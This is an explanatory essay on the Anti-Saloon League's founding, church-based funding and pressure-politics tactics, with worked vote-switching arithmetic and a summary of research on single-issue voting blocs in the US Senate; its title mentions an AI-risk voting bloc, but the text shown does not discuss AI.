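# The Anti-Saloon League, Prohibition and the Idea of an AI-Risk Voting Bloc

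## What was the Anti-Saloon League, and what did it replace?

The Anti-Saloon League was an American organization that campaigned to end the sale of alcohol. Reformers founded it in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893, and it became a national organization in 1895. Most of its members and money came from Protestant churches. It ran no candidates, but supported or opposed those of the existing parties based on their votes on liquor. Historians give it much of the credit for the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which banned the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors" from January 1920. The period of the ban, known as Prohibition, ended in December 1933, when the states ratified the Twenty-first Amendment, which repealed the Eighteenth. Supporters of the ban were called "drys" and opponents "wets".

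The temperance cause was much older than the League. In the early nineteenth century, Americans drank about three times as much alcohol as they do today, according to *Going Dry* (2011), an essay in *Humanities*, the magazine of the National Endowment for the Humanities. Temperance preachers at first asked drinkers to stop by choice. When persuasion fell short, many turned to the law. Maine passed the first statewide ban in 1851 and thirteen other states followed within the decade, but legislatures and courts soon undid most of these laws, according to Makeley's *The Impact of John St. John's Campaign in New York State*, a paper on the election of 1884. The Civil War then drew attention away from the issue.

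### The saloon

A saloon was a bar that sold beer and whiskey by the glass, very often with a brewery's backing. After 1890 beer overtook spirits as the country's main source of alcohol, and brewers competing hard for outlets opened more and more saloons. According to Ohio State University's *Why Prohibition?*, many places came to have one saloon for every 150 or 200 people, including nondrinkers.

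The journalist George Kibbe Turner described Chicago's saloon business in *McClure's Magazine* in April 1907, in an article that Ohio State University excerpts. A man with $200 could open a saloon. The brewery lent him the fixtures, paid his rent and license fee and delivered the beer, and he repaid it through a higher price on every barrel. In return he sold only that brewery's beer. Turner counted 7,300 licensed liquor sellers in the city, against about 5,200 grocers, and with that much competition few keepers could live on drink alone. Some offered free lunches or large measures, which left little profit. Others made more by allowing gambling and prostitution. When Chicago doubled its license fee to $1,000, a few hundred of the poorest bars closed and the ones with illegal sidelines survived. Turner made his name by exposing scandal, and he wrote about immigrants with open contempt, so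 his adjectives need discounting. His account of the credit arrangements still explains why many reformers lost faith in regulating saloons and wanted to close them.

They also complained about drunkenness, the enticement of young men, and saloon owners' grip on city politics. The League also had a practical reason to name itself after the saloon. Many "respectable" Americans disliked saloons, according to Ohio State University's history of the brewing industry, and a person could share that dislike without being a teetotaler. Some dry leaders expected that once the liquor business was gone, the churches could persuade the country to stop drinking in about thirty years.

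To its customers, the saloon was also a club where working men met and talked politics. Jon Grinspan, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History, told Wine Enthusiast (2021) that people who had moved within the country often had no family, church or synagogue nearby, "but what they have is a saloon around the corner."

### Drys and wets

Religion was the most visible difference between the two sides. The drys were largely Methodists, Baptists, Congregationalists and members of the Disciples of Christ, and the League made little headway among Catholics, Jews, Episcopalians and German Lutherans. The South and the rural North leaned dry, while the big cities leaned wet. Many immigrants from Germany, Ireland, Italy and eastern Europe had settled in those cities, so arguments about drink were often also arguments about who counted as a proper American. German immigrants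 had brought lager beer with them and regarded public festivity as part of their culture.

In *The Anti-Saloon Conflict*, an article from about 1896, the League's founder, Howard Hyde Russell, reported that Ohio's three leading Catholic prelates had endorsed the League's methods. Russell was recruiting when he wrote this, and the bishops had backed a bill for local option, which lets a town, ward or county vote to ban liquor sales within its borders. They had not endorsed a national ban. Later, according to Humanities, the League also found allies among labor unions, industrialists and African-American leaders.

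### The Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Prohibition Party

Two national organizations were already active when the League appeared. Women founded the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) in Cleveland in November 1874, after a winter of anti-saloon protests that had begun in Ohio. Frances Willard, its president from 1879, gave it the slogan "Do Everything" and led its members into other reforms, including votes for women. Humanities credits the WCTU with bringing millions of women into politics but concludes that it did little to move the nation toward a ban. That judgment is a little harsh, since most WCTU members could not vote and the organization later campaigned beside the League for the Eighteenth Amendment.

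The Prohibition Party tried to win elections itself. About five hundred delegates founded it in Chicago in September 1869 because they believed the existing parties either opposed prohibition or ignored it. It has run a candidate for president in every election since 1872. Its share of the vote was 0.1 percent in 1880, 1.5 percent in 1884, and 2.2 percent in both 1888 and 1892. It received about 271,000 votes in 1892.

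Those shares were small, but presidential elections in those years were extremely close. In 1884 the Democrat Grover Cleveland beat the Republican James Blaine by fewer than 24,000 votes nationwide, according to the totals in HarpWeek's *Blaine Scandals*. The Prohibition candidate John St. John, a former Republican governor of Kansas, received 147,482. New York decided the election. Cleveland carried the state by fewer than 1,200 votes, and St. John received 25,006 there.

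Makeley argues that St. John's campaign helped to defeat Blaine in the presidential election. Between 1880 and 1884 the Republican share of the vote in New York fell by about 2.2 points, while the Prohibition share rose by 2.0 points and the Democratic share barely moved. This suggests that Republicans switched to the Prohibition Party, but statewide shares cannot show how individual voters moved. The party probably did hurt Blaine, but the margin was so small that several other things could have tipped the state. Some reform-minded Republicans had deserted him over charges of corruption, and a clergyman at a Blaine event had insulted Catholics days before the vote.

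In 1888 the popular-vote gap between the major-party candidates was under 93,000, and the Prohibition candidate, Clinton Fisk, won about 250,000 votes. But neither election brought a national dry law any closer, and the reasons partly explain the form the League took.

One is that the votes came mainly from Republicans. Taking them from Blaine helped elect a Democrat, whose party openly opposed prohibition. The Republicans had merely dodged the subject by calling it a matter for the states, according to Woolley and Johnson's *Temperance Progress in the Century* (1903). (Woolley had been the Prohibition Party's presidential nominee in 1900.) So the drys had punished the less hostile party and put the more hostile one in power.

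The Republicans responded to the threat with a small concession. In New York in 1888 they came out for high license fees on liquor sellers, which stalled most of the defections, as HarpWeek's *The Fall Campaign in the Swing States* describes. The Prohibition vote there fell by 11,000 from the previous state election. The Republican Benjamin Harrison carried New York by 13,000 and won the presidency, although Cleveland won more votes nationally. The Prohibition Party had pushed the Republicans into a policy that its own platform that year condemned as complicity in the liquor trade.

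Sympathetic politicians could do little to win over Prohibition Party voters, because the party aimed to replace both major parties and might run a candidate even against a dry Republican. A voter who joined had to give up a party loyalty that often went back to the Civil War. A presidential race was also a poor place to seek a national ban, which needed votes in Congress and the state legislatures.

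The party also quarreled over issues other than drink. Its 1872 platform covered votes for women, the currency, immigration and the telegraph. In 1892 western delegates wanted a plank for the free coinage of silver, and eastern delegates refused it. At the 1896 convention a "narrow gauge" faction, which wanted a platform on prohibition alone, defeated a "broad gauge" faction, which walked out and ran its own ticket. The party's vote fell that year to about 133,000, roughly half its 1892 total.

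### The founding of the League

Oberlin, a college town with an abolitionist past, had been fighting saloons one at a time since 1875. The first saloonkeeper had a year's free beer from the brewers' association, but a committee of citizens visited him, told him he would fail, and paid part of his expenses when he closed. Later, volunteers stood at saloon doors and pleaded with customers. This worked in Oberlin because nearly everyone there opposed saloons. Elsewhere, opponents of saloons needed legislators who would pass laws against them.

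The man who drew that conclusion was Howard Hyde Russell, an Iowa lawyer and Republican politician. According to Ohio State University's *Howard Hyde Russell*, he had a religious conversion in 1883, gave up drink and trained at Oberlin as a Congregational minister. In 1888 he lobbied Ohio's legislature on behalf of a temporary Local Option League, and the state gave townships the right to vote themselves dry. He then left to serve churches in Kansas City and Chicago, and the Ohio movement languished until he came back in 1893.

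Accounts differ on when the League was founded. Westerville Public Library's *Anti-Saloon League Is Formed* gives May 24, 1893, and Time (1927) describes fourteen ministers, professors and tradesmen meeting in the Oberlin College library for the occasion. Russell himself dated the founding to September, at the town's First Congregational Church. Most likely, a small group decided to form the League in May and a wider meeting launched it in the autumn. By about 1896 Russell claimed more than seven hundred local branches and twenty-two salaried staff.

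Meanwhile, a separate Anti-Saloon League had started in Washington, D.C. Delegates from fifteen states met there at its invitation and formed a national League on December 18, 1895, with Russell as its first superintendent.

Three other men did most to build it. Purley Baker, a Methodist minister, led the national League from 1903 and brought a loose federation under central command. Ernest Cherrington edited and managed its publications. Wayne Wheeler, a lawyer who prosecuted more than 2,000 liquor cases for the League, became its chief lobbyist.

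### The League's three rules

The first rule of Russell's organization was to work on one issue. It took no position on silver, tariffs or votes for women, so people who disagreed about those things could sit on the same committee. Its Ohio board included Republicans, Democrats, Populists and members of the Prohibition Party.

The second rule was in the Ohio league's constitution: "The league shall form no political party." It would instead seek support from individual members and officers of every party, so a Republican could follow the League without leaving the Republican Party.

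The third was to support any candidate who would vote dry, whatever his party and whatever he drank in private. According to Westerville Public Library, the League stayed out of a race if both candidates were dry, set out to defeat the wet one if only one was dry, and looked for a dry challenger to enter one party's primary if both were wet. A politician could therefore gain the League's votes by changing a single position, which the Prohibition Party had never allowed. This let a minority of voters, delivered by the churches, decide elections.

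The League's early aims were modest, and it began with local option. Woolley and Johnson quote an official statement of its purposes, which promised new laws against saloons only "as rapidly as public sentiment will warrant." Its predecessors continued their work, with the Prohibition Party nominating presidential candidates and the WCTU organizing women, but from about 1900 the League increasingly set the movement's strategy.

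### Amending the Constitution

Advocates of a national ban eventually sought a constitutional amendment, which is hard to pass under Article V of the Constitution. Congress can propose an amendment by a vote of two-thirds of the members voting in each house. The states can also ask Congress to call a convention to propose amendments, but no amendment has been proposed that way. An amendment takes effect once three-fourths of the states ratify it. Congress decides whether state legislatures or ratifying conventions, which are elected only to accept or reject the amendment, will vote on it. The president has no formal role.

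In 1919, thirty-six of the forty-eight states had to ratify an amendment, and thirteen could block it. Nevada counted as much as New York, which suited a movement whose strength lay outside the big cities. The high threshold also suited a movement with allies in both parties, since neither party could easily reach it alone. Neither national party supported the Eighteenth Amendment when it passed, which *Constitutional Choices* (2018), a study of the parties' role, attributes to the need to manage divisions inside both.

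### Timeline

- **1893:** Russell and others found the Ohio Anti-Saloon League.
- **1895:** Delegates in Washington form the national League.
- **1905:** The League helps to defeat Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick.
- **1913:** The League announces its campaign for a constitutional amendment.
- **1916:** Voters elect a Congress with the two-thirds dry majorities needed to propose one.
- **1917:** The United States enters the First World War in April. Congress proposes the Eighteenth Amendment in December.
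- **1919:** Nebraska becomes the thirty-sixth state to ratify, on January 16. In October Congress passes the Volstead Act, which enforces the amendment and defines the banned drinks.
- **1920:** National Prohibition begins in January.
- **1932:** Franklin Roosevelt wins the presidency on a platform of repeal.
- **1933:** The Twenty-first Amendment ends Prohibition in December.

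## How did churches supply the League with voters and money?

The League's three rules depended on reaching dry voters and telling them which candidate to support. The major parties reached their voters through ward clubs and friendly newspapers. The League had neither when it began, so it turned to Protestant congregations, which met every week, knew their members by name and were used to giving money. In *Solomon's Stirring Plea For Boys* (1906), a Georgia supporter defined the League as "the churches in action against God's worst enemy." The League's motto was similar, according to Points, a blog on the history of alcohol and drugs.

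### From the pulpit to the mailing list

Recruitment usually began at a church service. Russell described the practice in Ohio in about 1896. On what the League called Anti-Saloon Sunday, every church in a town devoted one service to the subject, and a League speaker gave the address. Some speakers were paid and others volunteered. The Ohio league held 1,700 anti-saloon meetings in its first year and more than 6,000 in its second.

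One such speaker was the Rev. A. Bushnell, the League's superintendent in Missouri. In about 1908 he told a Kansas City church congregation that 68 of the 81 counties that had held local option elections had gone dry, along with 15 of 27 cities, according to the newspaper report in Vintage Kansas City's *League Is Making State Dry* (2008). These results gave his listeners a reason to donate to further campaigns.

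The Biblical Recorder (1903), a Baptist paper in Raleigh, North Carolina, printed advice that local leagues should get every pastor in town to preach on the same aspect of temperance on the same day. The article also advised them to drop worn-out temperance phrases, advertise their meetings under names such as "Good Government" or "Pure Politics", and use pledges to add names to the membership roll. It complained that some ministers and churches were "wanting in courage", so the League evidently could not count on all of them.

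Pledges worked like a subscription. At a public meeting, a supporter promised a monthly sum for a year, payable each quarter. A local collector gathered the payments and kept a small percentage, and so had a reason to chase late payers. One Sunday's appeal thus brought the League a year of income, along with supporters' names and a reason to contact them every three months. The method had a precedent in Oberlin, where a finance committee had divided the town into districts and canvassed it every year for the local fight against saloons.

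Russell later started the Lincoln-Lee Legion, which collected promises not to drink. According to Westerville Public Library's *Growing Influence*, the Legion gave the League better access to the churches.

The League's state offices are usually said to have sorted supporters' names by district and written to them before each election with advice on how to vote. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for the fundraising. Russell's account details subscriptions but describes no register of voters by district. The clearest early example of instructions before an election comes from Ohio in 1905, when the League was trying to defeat Governor Herrick. On the Thursday before the election, Wayne Wheeler obtained a confidential letter in which the brewers' association asked its members to help Herrick quietly. He photographed it and had thousands of copies in churches that Sunday, according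 to Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*. He sent the copies to churches and not to individual voters, which suggests that churches were still the League's fastest way to reach the electorate.

### Superintendents and boards

Ministers had run earlier temperance societies in their spare time, but Russell wanted full-time managers. Each state league had a paid superintendent, with local leagues below it and a national office above. In Ohio, field secretaries visited every local league at least once a year, and the state office had separate departments for public meetings, law enforcement, legislation and finance.

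Russell believed that the best leaders were "selected, not elected", according to Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League*, which summarizes the work of several historians. He looked for promising young men in the local leagues and promoted them. People who paid monthly subscriptions had no vote on policy. Boards of trustees, whose members came from the cooperating denominations, held formal authority. When League publications reported that a state had "elected" a superintendent, a board had made the choice, not the League's supporters. The boards could include members from outside the usual Protestant churches where local conditions called for it. Utah's trustee on the national board, for example, was Heber J. Grant, a leader of the Mormon church.

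Superintendents could make a career of the job and move from state to state. H. Thurston Laughbaum, an Ohio native, went to Oklahoma in about 1906 to help win statewide prohibition, and by 1911 he was the Oklahoma league's assistant superintendent and attorney, according to a profile in The American Issue (1911), the League's newspaper. Ernest Cherrington rose through the Ohio office and ran the league in Washington state before he took charge of publishing. F. Scott McBride, another Ohioan, spent eight years as a pastor and was in his twelfth year as superintendent in Illinois when he became head of the national League in April 1924, according to Christian Advocate's *More Leadership from the Hills* (1924).

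The League's paid staff grew from 22 people in Ohio in about 1896 to some 260 nationwide under Purley Baker, many of them lawyers. By 1908 only four states had no league. Smithsonian magazine reports that the League had 50,000 lecturers, fundraisers and vote counters for the 1916 elections, most of whom must have been volunteers or part-time helpers.

The denominations that supplied the money had limited control over this staff. During Prohibition, the Southern Baptist Convention resolved to give the League its "moral and financial" support. In the same resolutions, it hoped that the League would replace any state superintendent who was too old or otherwise unfit for aggressive work. The Baptists evidently thought that some of the superintendents were poor, but they could only ask the League to replace them.

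### How much was the League like a business?

In a 1980 article and a 1985 book, the historian K. Austin Kerr argued that the League was a new kind of political organization because it borrowed its methods from business. Humanities likewise describes the League as "structured like a corporation", with lawyers, statisticians, publicists and fundraisers on its staff.

Large companies of the period ran distant branches through salaried managers who answered to a head office, and the League used its superintendents in a similar way. It could therefore move a capable man to a new state, or shift its effort from town elections to a legislature, without first winning a vote of its supporters. It also avoided the quarrels that had split the Prohibition Party in 1896, because it had no convention of members at which a faction could demand a plank on silver.

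Comparing the League to a corporation makes it look more centralized and less religious than it was. The League did not own the churches as a company owns its branches. A pastor who disliked the superintendent could keep the League out of his pulpit, and the state office then lost both the collection and the audience. Most of the League's election-year workers were unpaid and worked because they believed the saloon was evil.

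Subscribers also had little power to hold the League accountable. Unlike shareholders, who can vote to remove a company's directors, they could only stop paying. This mattered when a local campaign went wrong. In Phoenix, Arizona, League members supplied witnesses against saloons that had broken the licensing rules. One witness was Frank Shindelbower, a boy from a poor family, who testified that several saloons had sold him liquor. The saloons lost their licenses, but their owners found that he had lied under oath, and he went to prison. Newspapers portrayed him as the League's innocent tool, and he eventually received a pardon, according to Citizendium. In about 1896 Russell had written that the Ohio league as a rule hired no detectives or lawyers and pressed officials to do their jobs. The League had moved some way from that position, and its supporters had no formal way to object.

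### Small pledges and large gifts

In the 1890s Russell and his colleagues had to raise their own salaries. Their finances improved after 1900 as more churches cooperated with the League. The number of cooperating churches more than doubled between 1905 and 1915, according to Westerville Public Library, and Humanities puts the number of contributing churches in the tens of thousands.

Most contributors gave small amounts. Several thousand people had subscribed to the Ohio league by about 1896, and its target of $40,000 for that year came to about $57 for each of its 700 branches. A few rich men gave far more. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Temperance Movement* names Henry Ford, Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller. Dighe's *Reversal of Fortune*, a study of the Rockefellers and Prohibition, traces the family's gifts in detail. The table lists some of these gifts alongside the income of two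 state leagues.

| Period | Amount | What it was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893–94 | $8,000 | Income of the Ohio league in its first year | Russell |
| 1894 | $2,000 | Rockefeller's first recorded gift | Dighe |
| 1894–95 | $24,000 | Income of the Ohio league in its second year | Russell |
| 1900–1915 | $183,426 | Rockefeller's gifts to the national and state leagues | Dighe |
| 1917 | $40,000 | Gifts from Rockefeller and his son | Dighe |
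| 1918 | $128,898 | Gifts from Rockefeller and his son | Dighe |
| 1921 | about $400,000 | Estimated yearly income of the New York league | Dighe |

According to Dighe, Rockefeller's $2,000 kept the young League going during a depression. If the money arrived before the end of the first financial year, it made up a quarter of that year's income. Russell credits "level headed business men" with some generous gifts but does not name Rockefeller.

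By 1900 the League relied mainly on small donations, and over the next sixteen years Rockefeller gave an average of about $11,500 a year. Smithsonian magazine puts the League's political spending before the 1916 elections at more than $50 million in 2010 prices, or very roughly $2.5 million in the money of the time. Even the $128,898 that the Rockefeller family gave in 1918 would have been about 5 percent of that. These figures do not support the claim by some opponents that the Rockefellers had bought Prohibition.

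The Rockefellers mattered more in particular states. More than 80 percent of Rockefeller's gifts between 1900 and 1915 went to the leagues in New York and Ohio, where he had large business holdings. In 1914, after a violent strike at the family's mining company in Colorado, he gave that state's league $10,000 to help pass a statewide ban. His son wrote that the Colorado gifts "were the outgrowth of our large business interests in the state." The Rockefellers expected a dry workforce to be more orderly, a different motive from that of a Methodist who pledged a small monthly sum. By about 1920 the family was providing almost a quarter of the New York league's income. An adviser, Raymond Fosdick, recommended cutting this share to about a tenth because such large gifts were attracting bad publicity.

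Large donors became more prominent in the late 1920s, when the League's ordinary income had fallen. The chain-store owner Sebastian Kresge offered $500,000 for the League's educational work in 1928. Subscriptions reached $650,000 within twenty minutes of the appeal opening, according to Time's *To Make a Better Country*.

### The press at Westerville

The churches also distributed the League's printed matter. Around 1896, *The American Issue* was a sixteen-page monthly with 25,000 subscribers, and the Ohio league had bought a little over three tons of tracts. In 1909 the League moved its headquarters to Westerville, Ohio, a town known for being dry, and set up the American Issue Publishing Company there under Cherrington. The company employed about 200 people and ran its presses day and night. According to Citizendium, it eventually mailed more than 40 tons of material a month, much of it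 for supportive churches to hand out.

Figures for the total output conflict. In one account the company printed 250 million book pages in its first three years, and in another it was printing that many every month by the end of that period. Forty tons of paper would make roughly 30 or 40 million book pages, so the monthly figure looks too high unless most of the printing left Westerville as freight.

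Some of this material was for the speakers themselves. An advertisement in Lilly's *Judicial Answers to Saloon Arguments* offered the League's *Year Book* to ministers, teachers and campaigners for 35 cents in paper covers. It had 256 pages, with seventy maps of wet and dry territory and reports on conditions in every state. Village pastors with no time for research could all take their figures from it, which helps to explain how the League kept a single message across thousands of independent pulpits.

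### Churches that stayed out

The split between dry and wet denominations largely followed doctrine. Evangelical Protestants tended to treat drinking as a sin that a Christian society should suppress. Liturgical churches, such as the Catholic and German Lutheran ones, which center their worship on fixed rites and sacraments, were more likely to teach moderation. Many Lutherans also objected in principle to using the state to enforce personal morals.

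Ancestry mattered less than this might suggest. Russell reported that all the Methodist presiding elders in Ohio, the ministers who supervised a district's pastors, had signed an appeal for the League, including the elders of the German-speaking districts. So German Methodist leaders, at least, were willing to help, while German Lutherans mostly stayed out.

The Black presiding elders also signed, which shows support among Black Methodists within a white-led denomination but is weaker evidence about the independent Black churches. The League's position was more compromised in the South, where drys allied with white supremacists who dreaded Black men having either liquor or the vote, according to Smithsonian magazine. The League had also used a fundraising firm, the Southern Publicity Association, that went to work for the Ku Klux Klan in 1920. According to *Racism Runs Dry* (Garb, 2017),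 the Klan used the firm's connections with local ministers to recruit thousands of dues-paying members. This shows that other causes could use a network of trusting congregations, not that the League approved of the Klan.

Russell had high hopes for Catholic support. Ohio's three prelates gave their endorsement, and he reported that the state's Catholic Total Abstinence Society had made him a fraternal delegate to its meeting. But abstinence societies asked Catholics to give up drink by choice, and a bishop's approval did not bring in parish collections.

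The career of William Anderson suggests how much the League depended on a state's religious makeup. Under him the Illinois league became an official federation of churches and campaigned for a local option law, which passed in 1907. By 1910 forty of the state's 102 counties had gone dry. Anderson ran the Maryland league from 1907 to 1914 and failed. The historian Thomas Pegram, whose work Citizendium summarizes, attributes this partly to Maryland's large German population and partly to Anderson, who attacked the Democratic Party and made no allies among the local bosses. The two explanations are hard to separate, but a method that relied on sympathetic churches would probably struggle where there were fewer of them.

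### Critics and the League's answer

The liquor trade noticed the League's church network early, and one trade publication warned that the League drew on hundreds of thousands of people "solicited by their various churches". Opponents then tried to turn church members against the League. The *Text-Book of True Temperance*, a campaign handbook for the wets, included a section headed "Lutherans Repudiate Anti-Saloon League". The political scientist Peter Odegard, in *Pressure Politics* (1928), documented religious sectarianism and intolerance in the League's campaign.

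The main objection was that the League was using worship for electioneering. A member who came to pray might hear an attack on the candidate he meant to vote for, then be asked for money to defeat that candidate. When challenged in 1920, the League protested that its work was "educational, scientific and charitable rather than political", according to *From Temperance to Wheelerism*, a critical article in the Catholic magazine Commonweal. This was hard to reconcile with Russell's statement, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, that the League existed "for the purpose of administering political retribution."

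The League's better answer was that churchgoers were also citizens. Its constitution barred it from forming a party or taking a party's aid, so it could claim that it asked Christians only to judge candidates on a moral question and did not interfere with the rest of their politics. The Southern Baptists made the same argument when they declared that "as citizens" they would oppose any presidential candidate who favored repeal, whatever his party. This defense is weaker for members who disagreed with the League but belonged to a congregation that had let it use the pulpit.

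Some supporters took the criticism as a compliment. *A Tribute From Those Who Know* (1912), by a dry writer, argued that the liquor interests' hatred of the League was the best proof that its methods worked. The brewers' hostility does suggest that they felt threatened, but it has no bearing on whether churches should do this kind of work, and the Lutherans who objected had no financial stake in brewing.

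## How could a minority of voters decide elections?

The League drew its followers from the churches, but in most states they were a minority of the electorate, and politicians had long discounted them. In *World-wide Prohibition*, an address to a dry conference in Columbus, Baker (1918) recalled a candidate for governor of Ohio who would rather have had one saloon on his side than ten churches, because the saloons always delivered the votes. Baker did not name the candidate and was speaking at a moment of triumph, so he may have embellished the story. But the candidate's reasoning was sound. A congregation that disliked saloons but always voted Republican could neither help a Democrat nor hurt a Republican. The League had to make churchgoers' votes depend on how a politician voted on liquor.

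### Promises and punishment

Before an election, the League asked each candidate to commit to a position on one question, usually a particular bill. It also published the voting records of sitting legislators. It then endorsed candidates based on their answers and records. If a legislator accepted the League's help and then voted wet, the League worked to defeat him at the next election, even when that meant helping a party that most of its supporters disliked.

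Wheeler explained his method to Lincoln Steffens, a journalist famous for exposing corruption in city governments, who visited him in Columbus. "I do it the way the bosses do it, with minorities," he said, according to Smithsonian magazine. A city boss controlled a few thousand votes through jobs and favors and could deliver them to whichever candidate served him. Wheeler had no jobs to offer, but the churches let him do something similar. In a close race, he gave his voters to the candidate who promised to support the League's bills. He also told Steffens that politicians were learning that breaking a promise to the League was "surer of punishment than going back on their bosses." Steffens was recalling the conversation and evidently found Wheeler a little frightening, but his account fits what the League did in Ohio.

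Odegard gave the method its lasting name in the title of his 1928 book, *Pressure Politics*. In pressure politics, a group wins a policy by rewarding and punishing politicians of any party over one issue, without running its own candidates. Odegard wrote while Prohibition was in force and the League was still active, so he could study the League closely but could not know what would become of it.

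Between elections, Wheeler kept up the pressure with floods of telegrams and mass visits to the legislature, which he called "petitions in boots". These reminded legislators that somebody was watching how they voted. Other tactics had little to do with voters. According to Humanities, opponents could expect private investigators to look into their personal lives and rumors to spread about their finances. William Anderson, who ran the New York league after his failure in Maryland, boasted of fighting mercilessly, and one of his targets was a dry whom he thought too moderate. Some politicians may therefore have feared scandal more than losing an election, which makes it harder to judge how much of the League's influence came from its voters.

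Warren Harding, an Ohio Republican, is the best-known politician to benefit from the League's indifference to private drinking. As a senator he voted for the Eighteenth Amendment, and as president he served whiskey to friends in the White House during Prohibition.

Critics saw hypocrisy in this, but the rule had practical advantages. It let the League support many more politicians, and a recorded vote is much easier to check than a man's private habits. The disadvantage was that the League won politicians' votes without changing their minds. A politician who voted dry only out of fear might stop when the fear went away, so the League had to keep up the threat after each victory.

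### The arithmetic of switching

The effect of a voting bloc depends on what its members would otherwise have done. Suppose a share *b* of the electorate belongs to the bloc, and a fraction *q* of the bloc would normally vote for the politician it wants to defeat. If those voters switch to his main opponent, he loses *bq* and the opponent gains *bq*, so his margin falls by 2*bq*. If they stay home or vote for a third party, his margin falls by only *bq*, because the opponent gains nothing.

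The bloc's campaign may also cause a backlash. If a share *c* of the electorate switches to the target because the bloc is attacking him, his margin recovers by 2*c*, so he loses only if 2*bq* − 2*c* is greater than his original margin.

Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the target would normally win by 52,000 votes to 48,000. The bloc has 5,000 members, 3,000 of whom normally vote for him, so *b* is 5 percent and *q* is 0.6.

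| What voters do | Target | Main opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 52,000 | 48,000 | Target wins by 4,000 |
| The 3,000 switch to the opponent | 49,000 | 51,000 | Target loses by 2,000 |
| The 3,000 vote for a third party | 49,000 | 48,000 | Target wins by 1,000 |
| The 3,000 switch, but 1,500 wets cross over to the target | 50,500 | 49,500 | Target wins by 1,000 |

The third row shows the weakness of the Prohibition Party. A Republican who voted for it reduced the Republican candidate's margin over the Democrat by one vote, while a League voter who switched from the Republican to the Democrat reduced it by two. St. John's campaign could hurt Blaine in New York in 1884 only because the state was almost tied.

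The other 2,000 members of the bloc add nothing to the threat, because they were going to vote against the target anyway. A bloc made up entirely of Republicans can punish only Republicans. The bloc in this example can cut the target's margin by 6,000 votes but his opponent's by only 4,000, because only 2,000 of its members normally vote for the opponent. The League therefore had good reason to put both Democrats and Republicans on its Ohio board.

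The same 5,000 people would have much less influence in a referendum, where voters choose only between wet and dry and a dry minority loses. In a contest between candidates, the other 95,000 voters divide over party loyalty, tariffs, railroads and personalities, and may divide almost evenly. A small group that ignores those questions can then decide the result. Smithsonian magazine gives the example of a candidate who has 45 percent support and wins with the League's votes added. This leverage has limits, because if his opponent has the other 55 percent, the League must bring over more than 5 percent of the electorate from the opponent's side.

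This is why the League preferred to work through legislators where it could. It still fought many local option elections, but to win those it needed a majority in the town or county.

### What the threat needed

The first requirement was a close race. In 1903 Myron Herrick won the governorship of Ohio by 113,812 votes, according to *Ohio Governor Election Results 1901-1929*, and about 57,000 of his supporters would have had to switch to beat him. In 1908 the Democrat Judson Harmon beat Governor Andrew Harris by 19,372, and fewer than 10,000 switchers would have reversed the result. A bloc of the same size could therefore decide one election and not another. Politicians could not be sure beforehand how close a race would be, so the threat of losing the bloc's votes probably also influenced some who turned out to be safe.

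A bloc can also use a party primary, where its votes count for more because fewer people vote. Suppose that only 20,000 of the target's 52,000 usual supporters vote in his party's primary, including all 3,000 who belong to the bloc. Those 3,000 make up 15 percent of primary voters, compared with 3 percent of the general electorate. If they would otherwise have supported him but all switch to the same rival, his margin over that rival falls by 6,000 votes, or 30 percentage points.

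The assumption that the whole bloc turns out is extreme, but single-issue voters do tend to vote more than others. *Guns, Environment, and Abortion* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Berry and Gersen that makes this point and uses the timing of elections to study how turnout affects policy. Primaries were of limited use to the League in its early years because parties in many states still chose their candidates for governor at conventions, where a boss could control the delegates.

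Voters also had to know what a politician had done. A legislator could tell a dry audience that he favored a bill and then let it die in committee, where no roll call recorded his part. The League made this harder by demanding that politicians commit to a named bill and then publishing the vote.

The League also needed a record of defeating legislators to make its threat credible. Before 1905 it had opposed seventy sitting members of the Ohio legislature, nearly half of the total, and had defeated every one, according to Smithsonian magazine. Humanities gives the same number. The League probably did not cause all seventy to leave office, since some would have lost anyway and others may have left for their own reasons. But a legislator deciding how to vote on a liquor bill could not easily tell which defeats the League had caused, and it was safer to assume that the League had caused most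 of them.

To carry out the League's threat against a Republican politician, a Republican Methodist had to vote for a Democrat, perhaps for the first time in his life, and accept Democratic policy on everything else. If too few supporters were willing to do this, politicians would learn that the threat was empty. The League made this easier by offering its voters a dry alternative candidate whenever it could find one.

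Finally, the people on the other side had to care less about the issue. *Guns, Environment, and Abortion* describes a modern case. After a gunman murdered twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, polls found that 90 percent of Americans favored wider background checks on gun buyers. The Senate still failed to pass them in April 2013. Many of the 10 percent chose their senators on that question but most of the 90 percent did not, so *c* was smaller than *b*, even though *b* was small.

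The wets had some committed voters of their own, especially in the big cities, but their leadership was divided. According to Westerville Public Library, brewers expected new laws to exempt beer, so they left much of the fighting to the distillers. Many drinkers also had little reason to react to a local option law, since it might never close a saloon near them.

### A model of single-minded voters

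*The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the same economists' work, sets out these conditions in a formal model. A politician serves a term of two periods and faces re-election at the end of the second. In each period she votes on an issue that most people care little about. She has her own opinion on it and also wants to keep her job. A minority of voters judges her on that issue alone.

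The model predicts that a politician who disagrees with the minority may "flip-flop", voting as she likes early in the term and as the minority likes when the election is near. It predicts no change if she is retiring or holds a safe seat, because she then has no reason to change. It also predicts a change only when the minority is of middling size, since a very small one is not worth pleasing and a very large one is worth pleasing all the time. Two equally strong minorities on opposite sides cancel each other out.

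Bouton and colleagues tested this on votes in the US Senate. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face election every two years, so on any bill some senators are closer to an election than others. They compared different senators voting on the same issue, and also followed individual senators through their terms. They assumed that Democrats by default favor gun control, environmental rules and abortion rights, and that Republicans oppose them.

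In the last two years of their terms, Democratic senators were 7.0 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights, or about 10 points when each senator was compared with their own record. Republicans became 1.3 to 2.2 points more likely to vote for environmental protection. Neither party's votes changed on abortion, where both sides have determined minorities. Retiring senators and those in the safest tenth of seats showed no such shifts. The effect on gun votes appeared in states with a moderate number of gun magazine subscriptions, but not in those with very few or very many.

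Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, is one example. He cast eleven votes on gun laws over the period and took the pro-gun side once, in 2008. That was the only one of the eleven votes cast in the last two years of a term.

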